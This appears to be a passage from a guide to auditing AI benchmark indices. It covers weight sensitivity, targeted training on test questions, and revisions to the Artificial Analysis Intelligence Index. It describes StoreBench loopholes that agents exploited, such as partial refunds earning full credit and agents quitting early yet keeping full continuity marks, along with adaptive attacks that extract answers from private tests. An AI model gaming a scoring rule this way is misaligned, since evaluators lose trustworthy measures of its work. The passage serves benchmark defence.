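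Deciding which results to count also mattered more than the weights in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has AI agents take psychology experiments in a web browser. It gives 15% of the weight to completing an experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to reproducing patterns typical of human behaviour. Four models stayed in the same order under three other sets of weights, including one that counted only the human patterns, and under three other ways of grading those patterns.

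Only 41 of the 100 sessions by one Qwen model produced enough data to measure the patterns properly. The model averaged 26.4 over all its sessions and came last, but it averaged 48.3 over those 41 and came third. Giving all the weight to the human patterns then moved it up to second. Counting all sessions penalises an agent for giving up, while counting only the complete ones shows how it behaves when it doesn't. An auditor who varied only the weights would have missed how much the ranking depends on which sessions are counted.

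StoreBench ranked seven models and CogArena four, with fairly wide gaps between most of them. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked thousands, many of them variants of the same few models, so the top model could lose first place much more easily. It is therefore unsafe to assume that one ranking will be stable because another was.

For two models near the top, the auditor can also calculate how much the weights would have to change to reverse their order. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point overall. It was four points ahead on FrontierCode and four points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, so each percentage point of weight moved from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would reduce its overall lead by 0.08 points. If the lead was exactly one point, the publisher would have to move 12.5 percentage points to erase it, which would reduce FrontierCode's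 weight to 2.5%. The lead looks safe against that change, but the two totals are rounded, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Step 2 produces a range of ranks for each model and the smallest change in the weights that would put a different model first.

### Step 3: Remove components and change the rule

The auditor next removes one component at a time, scales the remaining weights back up to 100% and records which models change rank. A large change means the ranking depends heavily on the removed component, so the publisher should be especially sure that component is a sound test. Removing MMLU-Pro, for example, moved the leader of the Open LLM Leaderboard out of first place.

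Removing components one at a time can miss a shared weakness, because a similar component may still be in the index. IBM still led HP in the SPEC results after matrix300 was removed, and lost its lead only when nasa7 was removed too, because IBM's compiler had sped up both programs. The auditor should also remove components together when they are highly correlated or when developers could improve them with the same method.

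Changing how an index combines scores can also change which model wins on the same data. Besides the mean, an index can use the median or one of two rules based on comparisons between models. The win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all tests. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tests. The table shows three models on five tests.

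| Model | Tests 1 to 3, each | Tests 4 and 5, each | Mean | Median | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 58 | 70 | 60% |
| B | 60 | 80 | 68 | 60 | 70% |
| C | 50 | 60 | 54 | 50 | 20% |

B has the highest mean and win rate. A has the highest median, and it wins by pairwise majority because it beats each rival on three of the five tests. Removing C, the weakest model, leaves A's win rate at 60% but lowers B's to 40%, so A then wins by that measure too.

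Stanford researchers have had to weigh this drawback in HELM, their public evaluation of language models. They first used the win rate because HELM's tests had different scales, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 they used the mean instead in a newer version, HELM Capabilities, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list.

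Changing the aggregation rule doesn't always make a difference. In the 2010 Human Development Index, Paruolo and colleagues found that all three components had similar importance, between 84% and 90%. An arithmetic mean would have been just as balanced as the geometric one.

Step 3 produces a list of the components, groups of components and rules that decide first place. If the leader changes under a rule that suits the index's purpose equally well, the publisher should describe the top models as close instead of announcing a winner.

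### Step 4: Measure resistance to targeted training

A developer who wants first place may train a model on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues calculate how many of an index's datasets a developer would need to train on to bring a given model to the top. They assume that the model then gets a perfect score on each of those datasets and that its other scores and its rivals' scores don't change.

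When an index is the mean of its test scores, the developer starts with the tests on which the model has the most room to improve. Suppose an index averages ten tests and a model trails the leader by 6 points, so it needs 60 more points across the ten tests to catch up. If it scores 60% and 70% on its two worst tests, perfect scores on those two would add 70 points, enough for first place.

Large gains on a few tests help much less under the win rate. Suppose there are 100 models and ten tests, and the leader is second on every test while the challenger is tenth. The leader beats 98 models on each test and the challenger beats 90, so the leader has 80 more wins in total. If training on a test moves the challenger to first place there, the challenger gains nine wins and the leader loses one, which shrinks the gap by ten. The challenger has to train on eight of the ten tests to tie.

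Gordienko and colleagues made this calculation for every model in two sets of results. One covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, as run by HELM. The other covers 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning test that the Open LLM Leaderboard lists as BBH. The table gives the number of datasets the median model would need.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
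|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The win rate is clearly the hardest rule for a typical model to exploit. But a typical model is far from first place, and a publisher has more reason to worry about models close behind the leader. Among the 22 models on MMLU, two challengers could take first place by training on at most five subjects under the mean, one could under the median, and none could under pairwise majority or the win rate.

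On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach the top with five tasks or fewer under the mean or the median, compared with 0.5% under the win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. Among the strongest contenders, the win rate may offer no more protection than pairwise majority, although their margins of error overlap.

For an index with fixed weights, the auditor multiplies a model's room for improvement on each component by that component's weight. Astra scored 42% on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 15%, so a perfect score there would have added 8.7 points to its total when it was in second place, one point behind Opus. No developer is likely to get a perfect score on FrontierCode soon, but a gain of ten points on that test alone would have added 1.5 points to Astra's total, which would probably have been enough to overtake Opus.

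Finding the smallest set of datasets under the win rate can, in theory, take too long to be practical. That difficulty gives a publisher little protection, since Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for both sets of results with standard optimisation software.

Their assumptions mostly favour the developer. As they point out, leaked questions may improve a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. But training can also help on tests the developer didn't train on. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on five shop tasks outside their evaluation, and its average score on the evaluation tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373. Counting datasets may therefore overstate how much work a developer has to do when several components share a format, as the command-line tests in the Intelligence Index do.

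The auditor can also try to cheat. Raghuvanshi and colleagues reviewed 756 early runs of StoreBench and searched its code for loopholes. In one, refunding customers 80 cents on the dollar earned as much credit as refunding them in full. They fixed each loophole and wrote a program that tries all of them again whenever the test is recalibrated. That program now averages 0.04, while simple programs that run the shop honestly score between 0.46 and 0.76. These steps protect against known tricks, but a new one might still emerge during a developer's training run.

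Step 4 gives the smallest number of components each leading challenger would need to master, along with a list of the tricks the auditor tried.

### Why recalculating the index can't detect redirected effort

Steps 1 to 3 change the weights, components or rule but leave every model's results as they are. A buyer can use them to find which existing model would be best under other weights, but a publisher can't use them to learn which models developers would have built under those weights.

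Suppose that an index measures coding but not translation, and that three developers' models each score ten points higher on coding and five points lower on translation than they would have without the index. Their order on coding doesn't change. If the index has several coding tests and all the scores rise equally, the ranking under any weights, or with any test removed, is also the same as it would have been without the index. The index passes all three steps, although every model is worse at translation.

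The model of developers' effort shows the same gap in symbols. The results under weights v are y₀ + Mv, where y₀ is what developers would have achieved without the index and M is the improvability matrix. An auditor who tries new weights u calculates:

**u′(y₀ + Mv)**

If the publisher had actually used u, developers would have responded to u, and the score would have been:

**u′(y₀ + Mu)**

The two formulas may give the same ranking, especially if all developers respond alike. But their difference, u′M(u − v), is the part of the score that comes from the developers' response, and it can't be calculated without M.

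Taking the results as fixed can also make a useful component look worthless. Continuity had no effective importance in StoreBench, and removing it would leave the ranking unchanged. But an earlier version of the score didn't count the periods an agent missed after quitting, so an agent could quit after five of 60 periods and still get full marks for continuity. In 16 of the early runs, the agent did quit. If the publisher dropped continuity because every current model gets full marks, a developer training on the score would have one less reason to keep its agent working to the end.

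Step 4 does account for a response to the index, but it assumes that only one developer responds, that this developer already wants first place, and that its other results stay the same. It measures how easy an index is to exploit, but not which useful work developers would give up to exploit it.

### Step 5: Audit the incentives

To predict where effort will go, the auditor needs to know how hard each component is to improve. Haupt and colleagues, whose model of developers' effort appeared earlier, have made the most detailed attempt so far to find this out. They audited the questions in OLMES, a standard set of multiple-choice tests for language models that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and tests of science and common sense.

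To estimate costs, they used versions of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed in only one kind of training at a time. Three versions varied the amount of pretraining, nine the number of fine-tuning examples, and nine the amount of reinforcement learning. For each question and each kind of training, they fitted a straight line to how the chance of a correct answer rose with the amount of training. They then converted the amounts into dollars, at about $0.0002 per fine-tuning example and $0.0005 per reinforcement-learning prompt, and found the cheapest way to improve performance on each question.

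| Cheapest way to improve the question | Share of questions | Median cost, with fine-tuning as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 12 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | 29 |

A 10% improvement cost about $385 for a question at the 10th percentile, $4,200 at the median and $37,000 at the 90th percentile. The prediction that equal weights would steer developers towards fine-tuning is based on these costs, as the study didn't observe how any developer divided its budget.

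To judge whether the improvements were worth having, Haupt and colleagues used a language model to match questions with 24 kinds of work activity, then compared these with the survey of what workers want from AI. Weighted by relevance, only 6% of the matches were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance, while 27% to 29% were to activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement. A developer who raised its model's OLMES score would therefore mostly be improving the model at things these workers hadn't asked for.

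The eight training runs that showed HellaSwag to be noisy showed similar noise in PIQA (practical everyday knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science). All eight runs used a model with only 410 million parameters. The noisiest questions came disproportionately from these three tests. This may be because the wrong answers in tests like HellaSwag and PIQA are designed to mislead weak models, so a small random difference in training can change which answer the model chooses.

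The audit has several limits besides the small size of the models. The estimates for single questions are very uncertain. One HellaSwag question ranked 1,489th of nearly 15,000 for how little effort it took to improve, but its true rank could be anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd. The pretraining results come from only three versions of the model. Each version changed only one kind of training, so the study can't show whether, for example, more pretraining would reduce the effort fine-tuning takes.

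A more serious gap for detecting redirected effort is that the study didn't measure how improving on one question affects the rest of the model. Haupt and colleagues excluded 16% of the questions, either because the model nearly always or almost never got them right or because more training lowered its chance of a correct answer. Excluding them makes sense for estimating how much effort it takes to improve on each question, but an auditor should look for questions the model gets worse at with training to find out whether work on one component damages another.

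A publisher could fill part of this gap with a smaller experiment on whole components. For each component, it would train an open model to raise that component's score, record the cost, and then test the model on all the other components and on a few qualities outside the index. The weighted sum of the gains on every component, divided by the cost, shows how much each kind of training raises the index per unit of cost.

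Suppose that raising the score on a test with a weight of 15% by one point costs $3 million, that raising the score on a test with a weight of 5% by one point costs $500,000, and that work on one test doesn't affect the score on the other. A million dollars then buys 0.05 index points on the first test and 0.1 on the second, so a developer would start with the second test despite its smaller weight. If training for that test also lowered the model's score in translation, which the index omits, the publisher would know before releasing the index that translation was at risk.

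## Revising an index in use

When an audit finds a saturated test or an easy exploit, the publisher has to change an index that people already rely on. Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026, including small patches. Two of the revisions changed rankings enough to raise the question of what a publisher owes the companies it ranks.

### From version 4.0 to version 5.0.1

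The table follows the version history that Artificial Analysis keeps with its methodology, but omits three patches. The category weights are listed in the order Knowledge Work (called Agents before v5), Coding, Science and General. The last column gives the share of total weight on held-out tests, whose questions or answers the publisher withholds from developers.

| Version | Introduced in 2026 | Category weights (%) | Tests added | Tests removed | Held-out share |
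|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | – |
| 4.1 | June | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | 18% |
| 4.2 | September | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 45% |
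| 5.0 | October | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 60% |
| 5.0.1 | November | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | None | None | 60% |

The 18% for v4.1 is the sum of the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for AA-Omniscience (12%) and CritPt (6%). The index returned to January's equal category weights in October, but its tests had changed completely. Of the nine tests in v5.0.1, six were added after v4.0 and the other three are revised versions of older ones.

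Saturation explains many of the early removals. VentureBeat reported in January that leading models had become too good to be distinguished by the old tests, and Artificial Analysis later removed IFBench (following instructions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) for the same reason. Saturation probably doesn't explain every removal. In the summer, the blogger datamager estimated when leading models would pass 90% on each test, and expected τ³-Banking (AI agents) and SciCode (scientific programming) to stay useful past 2028. Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking in September and dropped SciCode in October. By then it also wanted more realistic tasks and more private questions.

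### Two revisions in four days

AFP reported on 3 September that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis announced v4.2 of its index the next day and moved to v4.3 on 7 September. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so both models had scores on three versions of the index within a week. The scores in the first two columns are as reported at the time, and those in the third come from Artificial Analysis.

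| Model | v4.1 series | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Fable's lead | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Revisions to the Artificial Analysis index turned a clear lead for Anthropic into a tie, although neither model had changed. Version 4.2 moved a little over a third of the total weight from some tests to others. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that GPQA Diamond had saturated, that the new tasks were closer to real work, and that private test sets would make the index harder to game. It gave much the same reasons for v4.3 and added that each change was justified on its own merits.

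The company wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable through recent major model launches". It had been preparing v5 for months and decided to bring parts of it forward because leading models were improving so quickly.

The objection is that Artificial Analysis knew the results before it changed the index. When it announced v4.2, it already had scores for Astra and Fable on the new tests, so it could have calculated which model would lead under any set of weights. Knowing this could influence even an honest publisher. If one version's ranking looks right and another's looks odd, the publisher may search harder for flaws in the second. Holding updates back during launches doesn't answer the objection, because the publisher is still choosing the date with particular models in mind.

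The evidence that the changes were meant to favour OpenAI is weak. The largest addition in v4.2 was AA-Briefcase, with a weight of 15%, and Fable beat Astra on it. Astra beat Fable on GDP.pdf by 33.2% to 26.2%, which gave it an advantage of 0.7 index points at a weight of 10%. Fable probably lost more from the halved weight of GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which Anthropic's models had been well ahead in June.

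Version 4.3 moved only 15% of the weight to different tests. Astra led Fable by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was worth another 0.7 points, and it also did better on AutomationBench-AA. To close a two-point gap through 15% of the weight, Astra's results relative to Fable's would have had to be about 13 points better, on average, on the new tests than on the ones they replaced. But the totals are rounded, so the real change could have been anything from almost nothing to nearly four points. Artificial Analysis also switched its agent software from Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent when it upgraded Terminal-Bench, and one model may have worked better with the new software.

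Readers had little evidence to check all this against. According to the blog datamager, Artificial Analysis no longer shows its old leaderboards, so the blog had to recover them from the Internet Archive. A dated plan for v5, written before either model came out, would have removed most of the suspicion.

### The gap between proprietary and open models

With v5 of its index, Artificial Analysis announced that the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) had widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46.

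The Chinese technology site IT之家 attributes the 3-point gap to v4.3, but the gap was 9 points when v4.3 came out, with the best open models at 44. Presumably Kimi K3.1 Pro had closed most of it by late October. Moonshot hadn't released that model's weights when v5 appeared, and the best model that people could download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

The effect of the revision is easier to see in models scored on both versions. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on v4.3 to 57 on v5, while the open model GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32. The gap between them widened from 9 points to 25 without any new model release.

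IT之家 attributes the change to training on public questions, which had helped open models on the old tests but doesn't help on private ones. If that were the main cause, Kimi K3.1 Pro should trail Opus 5.5 mostly on private tests. The table shows the gap between the two models on three tests, multiplied by each test's weight.

| Test | Questions private? | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Share of the 12-point gap |
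|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 15% | 3.1 points |

These three tests account for about 10 of the 12 points, and 7 of those come from public tests, so private questions may be part of the explanation but not all of it. Terminal-Bench-Science is public but new, so developers had little time to train on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on the older Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, although both tests use the same agent software. Training on the older test's published tasks would produce that pattern, but so would being better at software than at science.

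Harder tasks are a second explanation. Open models already trailed on difficult tests in April, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the three best scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 44% for GPT-5.5. A harder suite would also widen the gaps between models of every kind, and there is good evidence that v5 did. The difference between the lowest and highest effort settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points on v4.3 to 29 on v5, and for GPT-6.1 Sol it doubled to 20. Both settings of a model share the same training, so exposure to public questions can't explain these wider gaps.

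If v5 widens every gap by a factor of 1.45 to 2, as it did for these two, the 9-point gap between Astra and GLM-5.3 would become 13 to 18 points. The actual gap was 25, so something else probably contributed. This estimate is rough because extra effort helps more on some tests than on others.

Changes to the weights of existing tests explain almost nothing about the gap. Four tests carried over unchanged from the last v4 release, and only GDP.pdf got a different weight, 5% instead of 10%. If open models were behind on that test, halving its weight would have narrowed the gap. The weights of the new tests do affect the gap. If FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science had received 10% each, and the remaining 10% had gone to tests on which the two models scored equally, the gap would have been about two points smaller.

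Artificial Analysis could separate the explanations with data it mostly has. For any two models, let dᵢ be the first model's lead on test i. The change in the gap between two versions is:

**Δgap = Σ(kept) (new wᵢ − old wᵢ) · dᵢ + Σ(added) wᵢdᵢ − Σ(removed) wᵢdᵢ**

The first sum is the effect of reweighting, and the other two together are the effect of replacing tests. A revised test counts as one removed and one added. To separate the influence of training on public tasks from that of difficulty within the second effect, the publisher would need matched public and private questions. AutomationBench would suit this because the index uses a held-out set of its tasks. Suppose that, on tasks of equal difficulty, open models score ten points lower on the private set than on the public one and proprietary models score two points lower. The eight-point difference would suggest that open models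 gained more from training on public tasks. If instead both groups drop by the same amount, but the gap between them is much wider on hard tasks than on easy ones, difficulty is the better explanation.

### When to revise and what to announce

A publisher can revise an index on fixed dates or whenever a test stops being useful. Revising as needed keeps the index useful when models improve quickly, but it leaves the timing to the publisher's judgement. In a busy year, almost any date falls just after a developer's launch, so the revision can look like a response to it. Fixed dates remove that choice. A saturated test may then stay in the index for a few months, but this does little harm because the test hardly affects the ranking.

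The publisher can also set conditions in advance for removing a test, so that anyone can check whether a removal was due. datamager proposes replacing a test once it is forecast to saturate within six months, and always keeping at least three tests that are too hard for current models. By the blog's estimates, the summer suite had only two such tests.

Announcing new tests early gives every developer the same notice, but it also gives them time to prepare. With months of notice, developers can train on a public test's questions, whereas notice of a private coding test mostly encourages them to improve their models' coding. In September, Artificial Analysis announced that v5 would give more weight to held-out tests but did not name them, which was a reasonable compromise.

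A publisher can keep an index's tests and weights secret until release and still prove that it settled them before seeing the results. It writes them down and publishes a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed it. When the new version of the index comes out, the publisher releases the document and readers check it against the hash. This is free, and it would have directly answered the September objection.

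Small patches need some of the same care. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The top three models had been within three points of one another in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a change of that size could reorder them.

### Linking old scores to new ones

datamager began with a simple question, which was how much better the best model had become since January 2025. The top score on the Intelligence Index was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although models had clearly improved. The new tests were harder, so every total fell.

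The most reliable solution is to run old models on the new version. Artificial Analysis does this for the models it still lists. After the August patch, all its published results used the new graders, and for v5.0.1 it regraded every model on CritPt v2. But reruns cost money, and a developer may have withdrawn an old model. Reruns also replace the published scores, so someone who quoted a score in June can't find it on the site in October.

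A cheaper method is to fit a line through the models that have scores on both versions and use it to convert the rest. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on v4.1 and 50 on v4.3, and Kimi K3 scored 57 and 44. A line through these two pairs gives:

**v4.3 score = 50 + 2 · (v4.1 score − 60)**

| Model | v4.1 series | Predicted on v4.3 | Actual on v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 48 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 56 | 51 |

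The line converts Sol's score well and Opus 5's badly. Two pairs of rounded scores are far too few for a reliable link, and a publisher would use scores from every model it had. But more data wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the two versions reward different strengths. Opus 5 was three points ahead of Fable 5 on the old version and one point ahead on the new, while Kimi K3 fell further behind. No single line can reproduce both changes. Conversion works when the new version tests the same skills with harder questions.

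For historical comparisons, publishers can also replace the weighted sum with a capability estimate from item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. This method can attribute a low score on a new test to the test's difficulty. Suppose a model with a capability of 1 scores 88% on an old test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2, then 27% on a new test with the same slope. Averaging the two scores would lower its result from 88% to 57.5%. Item response theory instead assigns the new test a difficulty of 1.5 and leaves the model's capability at 1.

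datamager built an index of this kind from old Artificial Analysis leaderboards and fixed the scores of old models permanently, so that adding tests can't change them. That keeps the history stable, but it also preserves mistakes. If an old model had trained on the questions of an old test, its capability is too high, and its poor result on a new test will make the new test look harder than it is. Every later model that does well on the new test then gets too much credit.

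### A separate series for progress

Artificial Analysis launched its own version of this idea, the Progress Index, on the same day as v5. It defines the index, which covers models since November 2022, as a single scale that stays consistent over time so that people can compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index for charts over time and the Intelligence Index for current comparisons. One chart tracks the cost of reaching a given level of capability, a comparison that would make no sense if the meaning of that level changed every few months.

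Raschka uses the first version of the Progress Index to measure how far open models lag behind proprietary ones, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. For each open model, he finds the earliest proprietary model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases.

| Open model | Lag behind proprietary models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
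| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Measured this way, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about two months behind, less than several earlier open models were. This lag and the gap in the v5 announcement can both be right, since a model can be two months behind in general capability and far behind on the particular tests that v5 added. Someone who saw only the announcement, though, might have concluded that open models were losing ground quickly. A lag in days also has the advantage that stretching the scale doesn't change it.

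A separate series for tracking trends is worth publishing as soon as people start drawing trends from the main index, which shows them poorly. The publisher can then replace saturated tests in the main index without disrupting trend comparisons. The series needs its own version number and a promise that old results won't be changed without notice.

### How held-out tests wear out

Private questions stop developers from training on the answers, but every published score reveals a little about them. As an extreme example, suppose a private test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The resulting sheet should score about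 60%, or about 79% if the person starts with 1,000 sheets.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015, in a paper on machine-learning competitions. For n questions and k submissions, the expected score is roughly:

**Φ(0.8 · √(k / n))**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 50% at zero towards 100%. How long a test lasts depends on the number of submissions per question, so larger tests last longer.

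More detailed feedback wears a test out faster. If the publisher splits the 1,000 questions into ten subjects and reports a score for each, every subject works like a test of 100 questions, and 100 answer sheets are enough to reach 79%, compared with 60% when only the total is reported. If the publisher marks each question right or wrong, one sheet reveals every answer. The publisher has to weigh this against buyers' and auditors' need for detailed results.

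A developer could inflate its score on the Intelligence Index by having many variants of a model scored on a private test before choosing which to release. Suppose it has 20 equally good variants, and luck moves each one's score by about three points. The best will look five or six points better than it is, which adds more than half a point to the index if the test has a weight of 10%. The advantage would disappear on new questions.

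Heavy reuse has sometimes done less damage than this arithmetic allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, an image-recognition test that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, probably because the new photographs were a little harder, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. This result may not carry over to CritPt's hard subset, which has 40 problems, because ImageNet is a very large test.

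Private questions can also leak while the publisher runs the test. Artificial Analysis tests many models through their developers' own services, so those services receive the questions. Grading may reveal more, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check the work in AA-Briefcase against its rubric, and an OpenAI model grades AA-Omniscience. Contracts can forbid a company to store or use what it receives, but the publisher has to trust the companies it ranks to comply.

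Several measures slow the wear:

- replacing some of the questions at each revision, as Artificial Analysis did when it removed public and saturated questions from AA-Omniscience;
- scoring only models that the developer has committed to release;
- rounding published results, and reporting subject scores only where a subject has enough questions;
- keeping a second private set that the publisher uses rarely and never reports in detail.

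The reserve questions also show when the regular ones are no longer a reliable measure, because scores on the regular questions will then rise faster. Another drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't check it for errors. Artificial Analysis corrected mistakes in the answer key of AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and mistakes in a private key are likely to go uncorrected for longer.

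### Stable weights or changing ones

Stable weights let people compare this year's score with last year's, and they protect the publisher from suspicion of changing the rules to favor someone. They also give developers time to tailor their work to the index. Suppose a developer has the resources for only one of two projects. The first would raise the score on a single test, weighted at 10%, by 20 points, which adds 2 points to the index. The second would raise the score on every test by 1.5 points, which adds 1.5. If the weights are certain to last, the first project is the better way to raise the index.

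If the publisher has a probability p of replacing the test before the model comes out, the narrow project's expected value falls to 2(1 − p). The broad project keeps its value of 1.5 as long as it also helps on the replacement, so it is the better choice once p exceeds 25%. When v5 replaced v4.3, 65% of the weight went to new or revised tests in under two months, so narrow preparation during that time was likely to lose its value.

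Frequent changes to an index discourage useful narrow work. Reducing hallucinations, for example, may take a year and improve results on few other tests. A developer who expects the publisher to drop the non-hallucination component before the work is finished will work on something else. If the publisher gives some companies hints about the next version, only their rivals face this uncertainty.

A publisher can get most of both benefits by changing the questions more often than the category weights. It would fix the weights for a year or two, so that a developer who works on coding or factual reliability knows the work will count, and replace the private questions in each category every few months. Version 5 has a large enough share of private questions to make this practical. When a category needs a different weight, the publisher should score all current models under both versions for a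 few months and leave the old table online, so that readers can see which companies gained from the change.
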